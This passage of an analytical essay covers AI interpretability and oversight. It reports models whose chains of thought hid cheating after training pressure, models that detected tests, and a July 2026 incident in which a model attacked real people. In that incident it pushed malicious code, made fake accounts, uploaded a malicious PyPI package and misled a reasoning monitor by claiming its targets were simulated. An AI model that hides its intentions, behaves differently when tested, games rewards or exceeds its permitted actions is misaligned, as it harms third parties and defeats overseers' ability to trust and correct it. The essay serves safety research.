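How much protection this gives depends on what models can do without writing, and that has grown quickly. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems, graded by how long they would take a student who is good at competitions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

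OpenAI told reporters that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not by design (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring models' thoughts to keep getting harder. Anthropic wrote in its review that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance, and that models don't always include all their thinking in their chain of thought.

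Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model often still cheated but no longer revealed the plan, so the transcripts made the training look much more successful than it was. Baker and colleagues advise developers against applying strong pressure of this kind to the chain of thought.

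More than one company has this problem. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also discusses chains of thought that training exposed to grading pressure, and Zvi's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds "quite a lot". Developers could make the same mistake with activations. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach warns that if developers rewarded models for activations that looked harmless when decoded, the models could learn to make the decoder's output look harmless.

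### Recognising a test

Before releasing a model, developers test it in situations where it could misbehave. Good behaviour in these tests is weak evidence of how the model will behave after release if it has detected that it is being tested. Some models write in their chain of thought that they are being tested, and when they don't, their activations may still show that they have detected it.

For the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into sentences and back into activations. The sentences indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without writing this in its output. According to AI Beat (2026), they indicated this in 16 to 26 percent of samples from evaluations and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The 26 percent figure comes from SWE-bench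 Verified, a set of programming problems.

By definition, no one could have found these cases from the model's behaviour and writing alone. The low rate in real conversations is some evidence that the autoencoder doesn't invent suspicion everywhere. But test problems have a recognisable style, and an activation that represents "this looks like a benchmark problem" may have no effect on how the model behaves. Decoded sentences can also be false, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. They treat the autoencoder as a source of hypotheses that such checks can confirm. AI Beat reports that when auditors examined models with a planted motive, those with the autoencoders named the motive only 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for those without them.

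Researchers have to change a model's activations to find out whether recognising a test affects its behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such an experiment using the Jacobian lens, which lists words a model is disposed to output. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model hadn't written. When the researchers removed the corresponding vectors, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well.

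The model's behaviour showed only that it passed the test. The lens showed that the model represented the situation as unreal, and removing that representation showed that it was probably restraining the model. This last step is the most valuable but the least secure, because removing vectors can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. Removing unrelated vectors of the same size from the same layers would help rule out general damage as the cause of the change in behaviour.

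### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 security exercises that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, but had left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants.

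In its chain of thought, the model called these people "personas", which suggested that it had made an innocent mistake and attacked because it believed everyone involved was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it what it thought of the attack.

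After about four such additions, the model said more often than not that attacking would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

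This is strong evidence against the innocent account, and it comes entirely from behaviour, written reasoning and questioning. It doesn't show what the model represented during the attack. A direct question may prompt an assessment that the model never makes while working on a task. In the attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues examined, models wrote about possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the model. Activations recorded during the attack could in principle distinguish a model that represents the victim as real and attacks anyway from one that doesn't represent whether the victim is real.

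Anthropic looked for evidence of this sort in another incident. During an exercise that was supposed to be offline, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic first said that Claude had believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation because it had inferred the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

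| Evidence | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Rerunning the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real | The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Showing the model single results from the incident, without the rest | It was much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than it had been during the incident |
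| Asking it about possible harm | Its answers varied, and it admitted more when told that no outside observer would see them |
| Analysing its activations | They "weakly suggested" that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it |

Anthropic changed its view mainly because of the reruns and the isolated results. The activations were consistent with this change, but Anthropic gave them little weight in its wording, and they would hardly have supported the conclusion by themselves.

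The incident also exposed a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested a new one on the transcript, the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the behaviour as harmless. Anthropic's real-time monitors, which block dangerous actions, reliably caught the behaviour. An inaccurate chain of thought can therefore be worse than none if a monitor relies on it to interpret actions that look dangerous on their own.

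Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI and Anthropic put them in similar situations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains this. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may account for part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from their reruns because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be informative.

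Internal evidence might help settle this question, but a readout of the word "fake" would not be enough, because Mythos 5 used the idea that its surroundings were simulated as an excuse to attack, while models that suspected a test of their own conduct generally held back. Researchers would have to find separate representations for "these targets are simulated" and "someone is testing whether I behave well", then weaken each in the newer models. If attacks became much more common only when the second was weakened, awareness of being tested would be the better explanation.

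### How much assurance the evidence gives

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, as well as weapons and automated research. The PyPI incident is a reason for caution about any such assessment. Anthropic admits that its audit before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a security exercise that had no solution within its limits and contained signs of being both simulated and real. It has since added such tests, but thinks other gaps are likely.

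METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents in Anthropic's own exercises. It will have access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is also sharing the transcripts of the July incident with METR. Transcripts and interviews would let METR test Anthropic's interpretation of what the models did and wrote. METR would also need the models' weights, or Anthropic's help in running them, to check the analysis of activations.

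### Narrower aims

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that month, recommends that researchers choose a proxy task, which is a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a safety goal. They should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and develop more complicated ones only when those fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but they should set a time limit and finish with a proxy task to check that they have found something.

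Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports the change with an example from Anthropic. When its researchers wanted to influence whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised tests, adding a vector to the activations worked better than more elaborate methods. His team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders also supported the change. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda called the most ambitious vision of the field probably dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

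*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical reply from 2026, argues that this approach selects for the wrong work. Interpretability takes substantial resources, and on a proxy task it has to compete with methods that don't examine the model's internals. Projects therefore continue if they beat the benchmark, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding of the model. The reply counts natural language autoencoders as a failure by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence and the sentence may be made up. This judgment understates their usefulness, since they helped in the Opus 4.6 audit, but both objections are good reasons to check their output.

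Another objection, from a reader's comment on the DeepMind statement, is that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific discoveries. Newton, for example, could not have justified mechanics by its results on a proxy task. This argument is hard to apply to any particular project, because researchers could use it equally well to defend unsuccessful work.

The strongest reason to continue the older programme is that it could help detect the most serious failures, such as a model hiding its aims. Barez and colleagues point out that training and testing based on behaviour are not robust against a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. A proxy task needs a known right answer, which nobody has for a model that hides its aims successfully. Researchers usually plant motives in a model instead, but real ones may look different inside the network. A method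 that accounted for most of what a network computes could reveal a mechanism nobody had thought to test for, though no method yet does this for a large model. The decomposition of a model's weights by Bushnaq and colleagues, published after DeepMind's change of course, is a step towards such a method, but their model had only 67 million parameters.
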